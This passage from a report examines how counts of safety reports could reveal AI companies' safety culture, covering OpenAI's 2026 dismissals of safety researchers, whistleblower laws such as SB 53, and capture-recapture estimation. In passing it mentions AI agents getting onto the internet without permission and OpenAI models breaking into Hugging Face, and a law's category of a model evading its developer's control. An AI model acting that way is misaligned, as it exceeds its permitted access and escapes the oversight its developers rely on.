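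If his account is right, OpenAI punished an internal report more harshly because it reached the people who oversee management, whereas if OpenAI's account is right, it dismissed him for mishandling information and he had also happened to raise a concern. A count of reports would be the same in either case. It would include his memo once, or not at all if nobody recorded it, and would omit any reports his colleagues decided not to write afterwards.

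### The three dismissals of 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying an investigation had confirmed violations of its policies. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside organisations that examined it.

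Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the fired researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, the other organisation in the investigation. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected a leak of model designs. It had reason to worry about security because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

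The three dispute OpenAI's explanation.

| | What they say OpenAI told them | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

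OpenAI maintains that all three violated clear policies more than once, and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Huo quotes an internal memo from a research leader: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But the company has not published specifics. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The company may have good reasons to keep the details private, including the former employees' privacy, but outsiders can't judge who is right without those details.

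In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Wang accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, told the executive within minutes, and asked the IT department again to remove her access. If that is accurate, she reported her own mistake, as aviation programmes encourage pilots to do. OpenAI may have objected to something else in her conduct, but colleagues who know only her version could easily decide to keep quiet about an accidental click of their own.

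Korbak and colleagues also complain that nobody at OpenAI can now tell what is allowed, because behaviour that was normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal. Reason's just culture is meant to prevent this. Under the substitution test, OpenAI would ask whether a similar researcher would probably have communicated with METR in the same way. According to the letter, policies for the investigation were still being developed while it was under way, which would make an honest mistake more likely but would not excuse someone who deliberately leaked model designs.

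The dismissals may affect internal and external reports differently. Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI objected to their contact with outsiders, so a cautious colleague might raise concerns only inside the company. But Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next", and staff who agree with her might stop doing either. Some might also write less down or talk in person more after reading about the phone checks, which would leave fewer concerns on record even if staff raised just as many.

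On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. Constantin reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November.

The evidence doesn't suggest that everyone at OpenAI was afraid before the firings. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that summer calling for a slowdown in AI development, and staff could disagree openly until the week they were fired. Korbak and colleagues are unlikely to flatter the company, so their praise for its earlier culture deserves some weight. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than sending a complaint about one's own executives, so we can infer little from the petition about whether staff would send one.

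### Leaving instead of reporting

People who think reporting is pointless may leave instead. David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, after three and a half years at the company. He had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told Simon in an interview that the "culture is broken" (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

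Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee's explanation that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear, which he said guarantees periodic failures that get worse as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, and said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it is strengthening its security and monitoring. The employee's essay does not seem to be about retaliation.

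A reporting form would not have captured this concern well, because Robinson was criticising the company's whole way of working and no single event would have prompted him to file a report. Staff may also report few near misses because they are too busy to write them up, even when nobody fears punishment. In that case, better protection for reporters would do little to raise the number of reports.

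Departures can also lower the number of reports, simply because fewer people remain to file them. Fortune (2024) reported that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, described this as "people sort of individually giving up", though he was already a critic of the company, and some may have left for other reasons. If each of the 30 had reported two concerns a year, their annual reports would have fallen from 60 to 32, even if those who stayed were as willing to speak as before. If the company hired hundreds of product engineers in the same period, its reports per employee would fall even further.

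A wave of departures can make a company look calmer because the people most likely to notice and report problems have left. A drop in reports could mean that these people are gone or that there are fewer problems, and the count alone doesn't show which.

### What public cases can and cannot reveal

A few well-known dismissals can discourage far more people from reporting than were dismissed. An engineer might stand to lose $1 million of unvested equity if the company fires her. If she thinks a report carries a 0.1% risk of dismissal, its expected cost to her is $1,000. If news of a colleague's dismissal raises her estimate to 2%, the expected cost rises to $20,000. The benefits of her report go mostly to other people, so even a modest change in her estimate could decide whether she reports. This is true whether or not her new estimate is accurate, and regardless of whether OpenAI or the researchers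 are right about the firings.

Publicity can also increase reporting. Reports at Boeing rose sharply after the door plug blew out, and the 2024 scandal led OpenAI to publish its policy on raising concerns. Some staff may feel safer reporting once lawmakers and journalists are watching. Publicity could raise or lower the number of internal reports at an AI company, and no company has published the monthly figures that would show which.

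The public cases are a much worse measure of how common retaliation is. Over two and a half years, four people (Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Balesni and Wang) have said that OpenAI dismissed them over safety concerns or work with outside researchers. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many employees raised serious concerns in that time. If all four accounts are correct, the rate is 10% if 40 employees raised concerns and 0.1% if 4,000 did. If OpenAI's account is correct in every case, the rate is zero.

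The count of four is also unreliable. The news rarely covers people who raised a concern and got a good response, lost a promotion, settled quietly, or signed an agreement that stopped them from talking. More cases might have become public after 2024 simply because OpenAI released its former staff from their promises. Journalists also follow OpenAI very closely, so a company with no public cases may just have received less attention.

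### What staff think of the channels

A survey could reach people who never appear in the news. The best-known evidence on AI companies comes from AIWI, which interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies and ran an anonymous survey. AIWI concludes that a large share of these workers do not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing, or that it was a trap that would make their working life harder.

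One respondent found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If that fear is common, counting dismissals would miss most of what keeps people quiet. At least one former employee said that a company automatically told managers when someone took training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage people from learning about the channel.

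AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, or what exact share gave each answer. The sample size greatly affects how precise the results are. If 9 out of 15 randomly chosen employees did not know about their company's channel, the true share could be from about a third to more than four-fifths. If 900 out of 1,500 did not know, the true share would be close to 60%.

A larger sample would not correct for who chooses to answer. People who distrust their employer have more reason to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers, so the results probably exaggerate distrust. But the most frightened employees may refuse to talk to anyone, which would bias the results the other way. Former staff and contractors may also know less about current procedures than permanent employees. AIWI presented these findings while campaigning for companies to publish their policies, and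 it had an interest in showing that existing systems work badly.

The findings are still a reason to interpret a low count cautiously, because employees can't use a channel they don't know exists. If 40% of staff have never heard of the hotline, at most 60% can report through it, and a company could increase its reports just by sending everyone an email about it. AIWI says that a low number of reports is not necessarily good. It wants companies to publish the number alongside survey results on awareness and trust, the share of anonymous reports, and the percentage of reporters who later left. The last figure would be better evidence than news stories of what happens to people who speak up, provided that the company compared it with how often similar employees leave.

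## Whistleblower laws and the figures outsiders can see

A company's promise not to punish people who speak up may be unenforceable. Most US technology workers have contracts that let their employer dismiss them at will, and AIWI warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that these terms probably override the promises in an internal policy. A law can give staff rights that a company can't withdraw. California and the European Union now have such laws for AI, and bills are before the US Congress. Any of these could change the number of reports at an AI company even if its culture stayed the same.

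### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

The law's main protection is for a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The company may not retaliate against covered employees for taking certain information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, and it may not sign a contract that prevents them from doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger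 to the public from a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or
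- a model evades the control of its developer or user.

Most near misses fall far below that threshold. For example, the OpenAI staff who saw agents on the internet without permission in May 2026 would have found it hard to argue to the Attorney General at the time that the agents might do $1 billion of damage. They would have had a better case that OpenAI was violating its own safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California's general labour law lets any employee report a suspected violation of that kind. But a near miss can easily happen without anyone violating a framework, so SB 53 gives the least protection to people who report near misses, even though those are the reports that should increase most as safety culture improves.

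Nobody knows how many people count as covered employees. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, says that a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could cover only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading applies. The law excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models.

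The list of people an employee may tell is also short, and doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say the company objected to their contact with outside safety organisations. Even if they are right, SB 53 would not clearly have protected those conversations.

If a case reaches court, the law favours the employee. Someone who shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal wins unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the fine for retaliation is small. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks the transparency rules. A company with billions in revenue would worry more about damages and publicity than the fine.

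### The anonymous channel

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must send monthly updates on its investigation and response to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

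These rules meet some of the conditions that Reason drew from aviation. Reporters can stay anonymous, and they get regular feedback. In hospitals, feedback was the part of the culture most closely related to how often staff said that events got reported. However, the law doesn't require the people who run the channel to be independent of those who can punish the reporter. LawAI notes that a company could put its own lawyers in charge of the channel, or an executive whom staff might want to report.

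Anonymity may also be weak. If only 30 people can use the channel and a report describes a test that four of them worked on, managers can probably guess who wrote it. LawAI points out that the law does not explicitly prohibit companies from trying to find out.

Staff need only good faith to submit a report through the internal channel, but they need reasonable cause for their belief to have a claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them. An engineer with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and have no claim.

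A company's count of reports could depend more on who may use the channel than on the company's culture. If 2% of the people with access to a channel used it each year, a company that opened it only to a safety team of 50 would expect one report, while a company that opened it to 2,000 employees would expect 40. According to AIWI, OpenAI's policy does not restrict who can raise SB 53 concerns anonymously. This is good for OpenAI's staff, but its count would not be comparable with that of a company that restricted access.

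### The EU's reporting tool

The European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the AI Act, opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025, about nine months before specific legal protection for reporting breaches of the Act was due to begin. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the EU's general Whistleblowing Directive would cover such breaches from August 2026, giving staff whose contracts come under EU law enforceable protection against retaliation.

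Companies that signed the EU's code of practice had already promised not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. That promise covers a signatory's staff wherever they work, while the directive's protection depends on the law that governs the employment contract. A researcher whose contract is governed by Californian law would therefore gain little from the directive, even if the model was sold in Europe.

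The AI Office might receive more reports after August 2026 simply because whistleblower protection began that month. But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI opened its new procedure for flagging misalignment in September, so nobody could attribute a rise in reports that autumn to the law alone.

### The bills in Congress

No US federal law specifically protects people who report dangers from AI. The most developed proposal is the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May with five other senators from both parties. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, a page that tracks the bill, showed it still in committee in July 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to introduce it again.

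Its protections may instead become law through the annual defence bill. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to that bill, which Congress always tries to pass, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved that chamber's version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is uncertain whether the final bill will include the amendment.

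The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover far more people and dangers than SB 53. It would protect contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to count. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report it to a regulator, a member of Congress, their manager or a colleague with the power to act. If the employer punished them for it, they could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

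The bill refers to a *failure to respond* to a danger, which could leave people who report early unprotected. The first person to notice a danger reports it before anyone has had a chance to respond, so a court that read the phrase strictly might decide that this person had not yet reported a violation. Sayidali and colleagues take the bill to protect anyone who discloses such a danger, which is the more natural reading given its purpose.

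They see other gaps in the federal bill. It would stop a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against a whistleblower, but the company could still ask staff to sign one, and staff who don't know it is unenforceable may keep quiet. SB 53 forbids the contract itself, though only for covered employees. The federal bill also leaves out unpaid outside testers and doesn't specify whether taking back someone's equity counts as retaliation. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, so protection for equity could matter more to many employees than back pay.

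A rival proposal, the Great American AI Act, would offer less protection. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the bipartisan draft would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. It would not protect an engineer who thought a model was dangerous but could not name a law that the company had broken.

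### Why a lawyer may advise going outside first

Dodd-Frank, the US financial reform law of 2010, protects people who report violations of securities law. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An employee who is fired after telling the compliance team about misleading statements to investors, but before contacting the SEC, has no claim under Dodd-Frank.

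Most worries about AI safety have nothing to do with securities, so the ruling directly affects few of them. It probably has more influence through the advice lawyers give. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, which tells insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially where the legal department handles the reports, because company lawyers have to act for the company. AIWI's own, milder advice is that staff see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern.

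Campaigners also cite figures on retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented involved people who had first reported internally. How strongly this suggests that internal reporting is dangerous depends on how many whistleblowers report internally. The table shows two invented groups of 1,000 whistleblowers. In each group, 100 people suffer retaliation, and 95 of those had reported internally first.

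| Whistleblowers who started inside | Risk for those who started inside | Risk for those who went straight outside |
|---|---|---|
| 750 of 1,000 | 95 / 750 = 12.7% | 5 / 250 = 2% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95 / 950 = 10% | 5 / 50 = 10% |

Starting inside is about six times as risky in the first group and makes no difference in the second. The first row uses the share of SEC award recipients who had started internally, which was three-quarters in 2021. Award recipients all reached the SEC, so this share leaves out the many people who report a problem to their manager and never go further. The share of all reporters who start inside is therefore probably well above 75%, which would make the extra risk smaller than the first row suggests.

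There is still good reason to expect internal reporting to carry some extra risk, since a company can't punish someone for a confidential report it doesn't know about. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a client to secure Dodd-Frank's protection by telling the SEC first, and to tell the company soon afterwards.

The advice should also depend on where the client works and what the concern is. In California, SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if they tell only a manager. The federal bill would extend this protection nationwide and to a much wider range of dangers, giving lawyers less reason to advise clients against reporting internally.

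### How each rule should move the counts

None of these predictions has been tested at an AI company.

| Rule | Internal reports | External reports |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's ban on retaliation | Slightly up, mostly from safety staff | Slightly up |
| SB 53's anonymous channel with monthly updates | Up | Down if the company acts on reports, up if it doesn't |
| Quarterly updates to officers and directors | Up if staff want leaders to hear, down if they fear exposure | Little change |
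| The EU AI Office's tool | Little change | Up |
| EU protection against retaliation | Up | Up |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it passes | Up | Up |
| *Digital Realty* and the advice that follows from it | Down | Up |

The monthly updates could raise or lower the number of external reports. An employee who learns that the company has fixed the problem has no reason to report it externally. One who is told four months in a row that the matter is under review knows that the internal route isn't working, and may go to the Attorney General sooner than someone who has heard nothing and is still hoping for a reply.

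The EU's protection could increase the number of internal reports partly by prompting companies to improve their own reporting channels. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer that companies often do this when a country passes a whistleblower law. They would rather hear about a problem before a regulator does.

Reports of losses of separation between aircraft about tripled after Denmark passed its aviation law, but that law also required controllers to report and guaranteed immunity for a clearly defined set of events. SB 53 seems likely to have a much smaller effect, because it doesn't require employees to report anything and they have to judge for themselves whether a risk is catastrophic.

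The number of external reports known to the public may fall even as the total rises. Until recently, AI employees who wanted to warn someone outside the company often did so publicly, by going to a journalist or signing an open letter. SB 53 and the EU's tool direct them to officials, who mostly keep reports confidential. A researcher who tracked AI whistleblowing through news stories could then conclude that staff had become more content or more frightened, when they had only found a safer way to report concerns.

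### What companies publish

Koch distinguishes two levels of openness. A company reaches the first by publishing its whistleblowing policy, and the second, "Level 2 transparency", by publishing figures on how much staff use its reporting channels and what happens to their reports. AIWI would like companies to publish the number of reports, how often staff who report suffer retaliation, and how satisfied they are with the process.

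Of the six major AI companies that AIWI follows, only OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the first level by December 2025, and Anthropic's policy was narrower. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. No AI company anywhere had reached the second level.

Anthropic had come closest. During a review with METR, it had informally shared some information about the use of its system, and its policy commits it to monitoring compliance through internal and external reviews. AIWI did not know what Anthropic measures, and the company had not promised to publish the results.

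Most outside assessments therefore grade documents. The 2025 study of twelve safety frameworks graded them on risk culture, and the Future of Life Institute's indicator from the same year covers how open companies are about their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's preliminary review of OpenAI's January 2026 policy is more detailed. AIWI found that the new policy significantly or partially addressed eight of its 13 recommendations on the previous version, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and credited OpenAI with giving the compliance team a central role, making safety concerns a separate category, and setting deadlines for replies.

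The review also found that the policy does not explicitly commit OpenAI to several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates during an investigation, quarterly updates to officers and directors, and a separate route for reports about senior leaders. It found nothing in the policy about how OpenAI monitors the system or whether anyone regularly tells the board, staff or the public how much people use it. AIWI notes that OpenAI may do all of this without having written it into the policy.

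AIWI knows more about these policies than most outsiders, but its review can't show that its advice led to the changes, because OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations. The review also doesn't show whether staff trust the system more. OpenAI's policy grew from 3 pages to 13, but its length doesn't indicate whether staff filed more reports, or any at all.

SB 53 makes it harder for large AI developers to excuse not publishing how many internal safety reports they receive. A large developer must now share the reports from its anonymous channel with its officers and directors every quarter, so someone at the company has to collect them. Publishing the total would take almost no extra work, but a company would have a reason to withhold it if it expected readers to treat a high number as a sign of danger.

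### What California will publish

The first official figures should come from California. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required agency reports, confirms the date and lists the Governor and the Legislature as recipients. The entry has a space for a link to each annual report, which suggests the public will be able to read them. The employees' original reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

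These figures will cover only external reports, so they will not include someone who used a company's anonymous channel and was satisfied with the result. They will also leave out reports that the Attorney General's office has received but not reviewed, so a backlog there could make it look as if employees were reporting little.

California's law does not require the Attorney General's report to break down disclosures by company, and the report must not include anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. Because the law covers so few companies, naming them might compromise it. If California reports 12 disclosures in total, readers may be unable to tell whether they came from six companies or from one with a serious problem. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, publishes the number of allegations from each site every year, which let outsiders see that St. Lucie stood out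 in 2024.

A trend would also be hard to interpret. If the Attorney General's count doubles by January 2028, staff may have become more worried or more willing to report, more companies may have passed the law's thresholds, or more employees may have learned about their rights from the notices that companies must give them. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only one large frontier developer, OpenAI, from public information. The same week, Kodama and Chen listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that California and EU rules govern. Without knowing how many companies and employees the law covers, nobody can turn the count into a rate.

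The Attorney General's annual reports might not continue long enough to show a trend. The draft Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, and SB 53 is probably one of them. The draft's summary mentions no federal replacement for the annual reports.

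## How the prediction could be tested at AI companies

To test the claim that a better safety culture brings more reports, researchers would have to derive narrower predictions from it and write them down before seeing any data. For each prediction, they would need to give the expected direction of the effect, the reason for it, and the rival explanation most likely to produce the same result.

### Seven predictions

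| Quantity | Expected change as culture improves | Reason | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | Up while most events go unreported, down later | Staff notice more and hold less back | More is going wrong, or the company logs more channels |
| Share of reports that are near misses | Up | People often report serious harm anyway, so candour mostly adds minor events | The company widened its definition, or staff hide serious events |
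| Share filed anonymously | Down | People who trust the company give their names | The company logs more conversations, where it already knows the name |
| Internal reports as a share of internal and external ones | Up | Staff expect managers to act | Contracts or fear block the outside route |
| Share about senior decisions | Up | Fear suppresses these reports most | Leaders are making worse decisions |
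| Time to a response | Down | Managers treat concerns as urgent | The cases are easier, or managers close them early |
| Repeat use by the same reporter | Up | People come back if their first report achieved something | The same people keep meeting the same unfixed fault |

The number of reports per 100 employees is the weakest of the seven tests. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 4,052 organisations, with a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. The middle 80% of organisations ranged from 0.3 to 13.6. The median was 2.36 for organisations that logged emails and conversations as well as web forms and hotline calls, and 1.06 for those that logged only forms and calls. A company might therefore double its rate just by recording concerns that employees already raise with managers. NAVEX also leaves out organisations with fewer than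 ten reports a year.

If a company published a target for the number of reports, people would pad the count with trivial reports. Targets for low numbers also distort counts. Moore, Cigularov and colleagues (2013), in *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries*, describe an earlier study of manufacturing workers. About 30% had lost work time or worked under restrictions because of an injury, but the official log showed an injury for only 5%. The researchers attributed part of the gap to managers' unrealistic goals for recorded injuries.

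The prediction about near misses has better support. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, a review of hospital research, found that staff were more likely to report incidents that caused severe harm. In Moore and colleagues' own survey, 36 of 135 construction workers said they had left an injury unreported, and 72% of those 36 said it was too small to need a report. Reports of minor events therefore have the most room to grow. Suppose a company has 10 harmful events, of which staff report 8, and 90 near misses, of which they report 9. Near misses make up 53% of reports. If staff start reporting 36 of the near misses, the share rises to 82%. But the share would also rise if the 8 reports of harmful events disappeared, so the company should publish the number of each kind of report as well as the share.

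The median share of anonymous reports in NAVEX's data fell from 65% in 2009 to 55% in 2025. Security Magazine, covering an earlier edition, attributed the decline to growing trust, but added that some people may give their names in case they later take the matter to a regulator. The mix of reporting channels affects the share at least as much, so a fair comparison looks at one channel at a time. In 2025, the median anonymous share was 71% for web forms, 50% for hotline calls and 3% for all other channels, including conversations. If a company with 50 web reports began logging 50 conversations as well, its anonymous share would drop from about 71% to 37% even if nobody trusted it more.

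The anonymous share of reports could be a misleading sign at first, because an anonymous form may attract people who would otherwise have said nothing. The share would then rise even as candour improved. A company could recognise this by counting named and anonymous reports separately, since the number of named reports would hold steady.

The hotline study by Stubben and Welch is mildly encouraging about the relationship between internal and external reports. It found no increase in external reports at companies with more hotline reports, and Welch's summary for NAVEX goes further, saying that these companies had fewer external reports. At an AI company, the ratio of internal to external reports would also depend on what contracts allow and which agencies accept reports, so it is safest to compare periods in which neither changed. Draft guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, suggests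 making the same comparison for retaliation complaints alone. These complaints are more directly related to fear than the total number of reports is.

There is little evidence about senior decisions. The closest hotline data are probably complaints of retaliation, since most of them accuse someone with power over the reporter. They made up 1.2% of reports to NAVEX's clients in 2025, and investigators substantiated 16% of them, compared with a median of 44% for all allegations. These complaints may be weaker than most, or investigators may be reluctant to find against managers. An AI company should therefore track the outcomes of reports about executives as well as the number of reports.

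Staff seem to respond to how their employer handles reports. In *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, a hospital risk manager said that when staff "see seriousness and actions taken, they report more." In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 31.3% of staff said that a lack of feedback discouraged them from reporting. Stubben and Welch counted managers' follow-up as a sign of an active system, and Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* notes that companies with more follow-up faced fewer lawsuits.

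However, response times are easy to misread. NAVEX's median time to close a case rose from 21 to 28 days in 2025, while reporting reached a record. Cases can take longer to close when employees report more and the company does not hire more investigators. The time also depends on the type of case, with a median of 16 days for imminent threats and 68 for bribery. Some organisations also mark a case as closed on the day they refer it to another department. A better measure would be the time until someone decides what to do about the hazard, compared across cases of similar severity.

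Repeat use has the most rival explanations. *2015 Ethics & Compliance Hotline Benchmark Report* (Penman and O'Mara, 2015) found that the median share of reporters who had reported before rose from 24% in 2010 to 32% in 2014. Investigators substantiated 42% of repeat reporters' claims, compared with 38% for first-time reporters, so repeat reporters were not mostly people who file baseless complaints. The report suggests that they were satisfied the first time, but also that they may work where misconduct is common, distrust every route except the hotline, or want a record in case they need to go outside the company. The share also tends to rise as a channel ages, because more people have had time to use it once. To separate these explanations, researchers could follow people after their first report and check whether those who received a useful answer were more likely to report again. They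 would need several years of data, since many people may file nothing in a given year, as 77.4% of staff in the Kuwaiti hospitals did.

The NRC's draft suggests another useful measure, which is whether each serious problem was discovered by staff, by an outsider, or because something failed. As safety culture improves, staff should find a growing share of these problems. The Hugging Face break-in would count against OpenAI by this measure, because the victim announced it first.

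### Estimating the capture rate from two sources

All seven predictions are indirect. The capture rate is closer to what people disagree about, and researchers can estimate it with a second list of events that does not depend on staff reports.

Suppose staff report 30 events in a year. An audit of the logs finds 50, and 15 events are on both lists. Of the 50 events in the audit, staff had reported 15, or 30%. If the audited events are typical, staff also reported 30% of all events, so the 30 they reported must be 30% of the total:

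total = 30 × 50 / 15 = 100

| | In the audit | Not in the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff reported it** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **Staff did not report it** | 35 | 35 (estimated) | 70 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Researchers have seen 65 events and infer another 35 that neither source recorded. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough, and the 95% interval for the capture rate runs from about 19% to 44%.

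*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* applied the method on a much larger scale. One register held 70,063 injuries, another held 44,075, and 31,189 were in both. The study estimated that about 13,500 more injuries were in neither. Under-reporting was 22.6% among workers in precarious jobs and 15% among those in standard ones. This difference is a reason for AI companies to estimate the rate for contractors separately.

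The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that events on one list are no more or less likely than other events to be on the second. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study, explains that the method underestimates the total if events on one list are more likely to be on the second, and overestimates it if they are less likely. The table shows both errors at a company where the true total is 100 and staff report 30.

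| How the sources are related | Events on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15 | 100 | 30% |
| Conspicuous events reach both | 25 | 60 | 50% |
| Staff skip what the monitor has caught | 5 | 300 | 10% |

Both kinds of failure are likely at an AI company. A server crash caused by an agent will show up in the logs and in people's inboxes. But staff may not bother to report what a monitor has already caught. Auditors can reduce the problem by searching a random sample of agent activity without seeing the staff reports, and by using logs that do not trigger alerts. They cannot remove it, because no direct test shows whether two sources are independent.

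The Swedish study adjusted for sex, age and country of birth to make the assumption more plausible. Without that adjustment, the formula gives about 16,100 missing injuries instead of 13,500. An AI company could likewise estimate severe and minor events separately. It could also focus on changes in the capture rate. If the two sources are related in the same way every year, the bias affects each year's estimate similarly, so a large rise in the capture rate is still informative.

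Some errors come from the audit itself. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a hospital study, notes that reviewers often disagree about what counts as an adverse event and may miss some that staff had reported. At an AI company, auditors would also have to decide whether a log entry and a staff report describe the same event. If they miss a match, the overlap shrinks and the capture rate looks too low.

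An audit of logs can find only what was logged, so it would have missed the unlogged exchanges on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Concerns about a decision, such as an executive's choice to shorten a test, also leave little trace in logs. Exit interviews could be the second source for these concerns. The NRC's draft recommends them because departing employees may mention concerns they were uncomfortable raising before. However, people who kept quiet for years are probably more likely to speak then, so the two lists would not be independent. A non-disparagement clause in the exit papers could also discourage people from speaking.

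The nearest precedent for using capture rates to test the prediction comes from construction. Moore and colleagues summarise a study by Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, who compared the injury logs of 37 companies with records from an insurance programme. Companies with a poor safety climate left significantly more injuries out of their logs. This is better evidence for the first view of report counts than a correlation with raw totals, because the insurance records include injuries that the companies did not log. However, injured workers have a financial reason to make a claim, and nobody has a similar reason to document a model's near miss.

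### Planted events and invented scenarios

A company can measure how often staff report events by creating some itself, since it then knows exactly how many there were. A small team could place harmless but reportable events in ordinary work, such as a log in which an agent seems to have reached a forbidden address, and count how many staff report. If they report 6 of 20, the capture rate for that kind of event is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 52%. When an event goes unreported, access records can show who opened the log. If nobody did, the problem is that staff didn't see the event. If some people opened it, they either failed to recognise the event or kept quiet, and asking them afterwards may show which. The company can also measure how long managers take to respond to reports.

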